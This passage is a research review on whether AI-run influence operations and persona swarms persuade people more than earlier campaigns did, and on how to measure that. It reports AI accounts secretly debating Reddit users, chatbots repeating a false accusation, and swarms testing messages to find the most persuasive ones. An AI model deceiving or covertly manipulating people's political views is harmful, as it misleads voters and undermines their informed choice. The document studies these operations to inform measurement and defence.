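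Mixing AI with people can reduce polarisation, the opposite of what critics fear. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) put participants in networks of 25 and had them choose and revise statements on a divisive subject over eight rounds. Networks that were half human and half AI ended up less polarised than all-human ones. The results are preliminary, and AI agents working for an operator would behave differently.

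*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a whole campaign on an artificial social network with up to 100,000 AI agents, some of them operators and the rest ordinary users. When a user comes across an operator's post, a language model assesses it, and a fixed rule determines whether and how much the user's views change. The researchers compare the results with those of the same simulation run without the operators. They caution that this does not estimate real-world persuasion, because the outcome depends on the rule they chose. The comparison measures the effect of the whole operation, so isolating AI's share would require another run in which the operators could only copy and paste.

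In a field experiment on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, a forum where users invite others to change their minds, outside researchers secretly used AI accounts to debate users. They stopped after an ethical backlash. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) studies the persuasive tactics in an archive of the accounts' comments. The archive cannot show how many more minds the AI accounts changed than human commenters would have.

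Schroeder and colleagues also suggest that a swarm could run millions of small tests and spread whichever messages worked best. This would be easier for clicks than for votes, because detecting a small change in voting takes a huge sample and an operator can't see how anyone voted. The tests could quickly show which posts attract attention, but those may not be the posts that persuade. Private conversations would provide better information, because people often say whether an argument has convinced them.

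### Whether older results still apply

Simon and Altay argue that people worried about AI focus too much on the supply of false content and neglect the demand for it. The internet already has plenty of misinformation for those who want it. Better fakes may add little, because an old photograph with a false caption is often enough to mislead people. AI also can't easily make people trust an unknown source, and it lowers the cost of writing personalised messages but not of reaching people with them.

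AI can also supply companions who are always available and happy to talk about politics, and these are scarcer than articles. Simon and Altay doubt that such relationships would change many votes, citing research that offers limited evidence that even long-term romantic partners change each other's politics much. But couples often agree from the start, and most are not trying to convert each other. An AI persona could choose people who disagree with it and try to persuade them for months, though nobody has yet measured how many people would let it.

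Shapiro draws a conclusion similar to Simon and Altay's from the record of past operations. According to CREST, he reported that only China and Russia were still starting new campaigns abroad by 2023, and that direct exposure in the United States was tiny. Any large effect there would have to come from something other than direct exposure. He also found that language models did not consistently repeat Russian propaganda and tended to give equivocal answers where evidence was scarce.

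A year later, Gemini and Copilot repeated the false accusation against James Talarico before much reliable information about it existed, so equivocal answers are not a dependable safeguard. Shapiro also accepts that small, short-term effects are possible on less prominent issues, and AI makes those issues cheaper to target. *Assessing Foreign Interference During the "Year of Elections"*, by Greene, Imbrogno and Shapiro, found clear evidence of interference in 30 per cent of the 63 national elections held in 2024, with Russia targeting more of them than everyone else combined. These figures don't show whether the interference worked.

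Schroeder and colleagues accept that the Internet Research Agency had no detectable effect on Twitter users' opinions, but attribute this partly to its reliance on human staff, who were expensive and could test and revise only so many messages. *Countdown to the Midterms* (Linzer and Harper, 2025) also warns against treating the absence of an AI catastrophe in 2024 as a sign of stability. Conversational AI persuades people better than most material in older studies. The researchers Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, think it could be "much more influential than conventional campaign media".

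The sceptics' best answer is that the Internet Research Agency was limited by its audience, and AI personas would be too if they attracted the same followers. The experiments that made conversational AI look persuasive paid people to take part. Even a better persuader gains little from talking to someone who already agrees.

Older studies that found no measurable effect apply best to operations that use AI to write more of the same kinds of post. They are a weaker guide to AI personas that join a community of undecided voters and talk to them one at a time, because studies of Russia's Internet Research Agency barely tested that approach. If AI personas have overcome the limits of earlier operations, their audiences should include more people outside the operation's natural supporters. Researchers could check who the audiences are before trying to measure any change in votes.

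### The same operation with and without AI

To isolate AI's added effect, researchers need to compare at least three groups of similar people: one that no operation targets, one that an operation targets without AI, and one that the same operation targets with AI. They have to record both what each person saw and what that person later believed or did. Otherwise they can't tell whether AI made the messages more persuasive or only helped them reach more people.

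Researchers comparing an AI operation with one that doesn't use AI have to decide what to keep equal. Giving both operations the same number of posts would test whether AI writes better posts. Giving them the same budget would also measure the effect of the extra posts, conversations and promotion that AI makes affordable, which is closer to the choice a sponsor faces. The AI operation could have no more effect than the other with the same number of posts, but a much larger effect with the same budget.

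*Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes a practical way to run part of this comparison. Volunteers install a browser plugin that changes what they see on a real social media site and records their clicks, likes, shares and comments. Researchers could use such a plugin to add human-written or AI-written campaign posts at random, then survey the volunteers about their views. Unlike the people on Reddit, the volunteers would have agreed to take part, although knowing about the study might make them more suspicious. Like the tool in Kim and colleagues' advert study, the plugin would miss what people see in phone apps.

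*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a research agenda focused on Africa, proposes comparing centrally coordinated accounts, adaptive groups of AI agents, and campaigns that combine people with AI. Adding a group of personas run entirely by people would show how much the AI contributes. Effects on votes would be difficult to measure in such a trial. If AI raised an operation's effect from 0.5 to 0.75 percentage points, researchers would need hundreds of thousands of people in each group to detect the difference. A trial of a few thousand volunteers could measure exposure and large changes in attitude.

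Researchers could get larger samples from data on real operations. They could combine records from AI companies and platforms to match AI-assisted operations with operations without AI that had similar targets, budgets and starting audiences, then compare how the people reached by each operation changed over time. The matching would have to account for operators' skill, because those who adopt AI early may also be better at other parts of the work.
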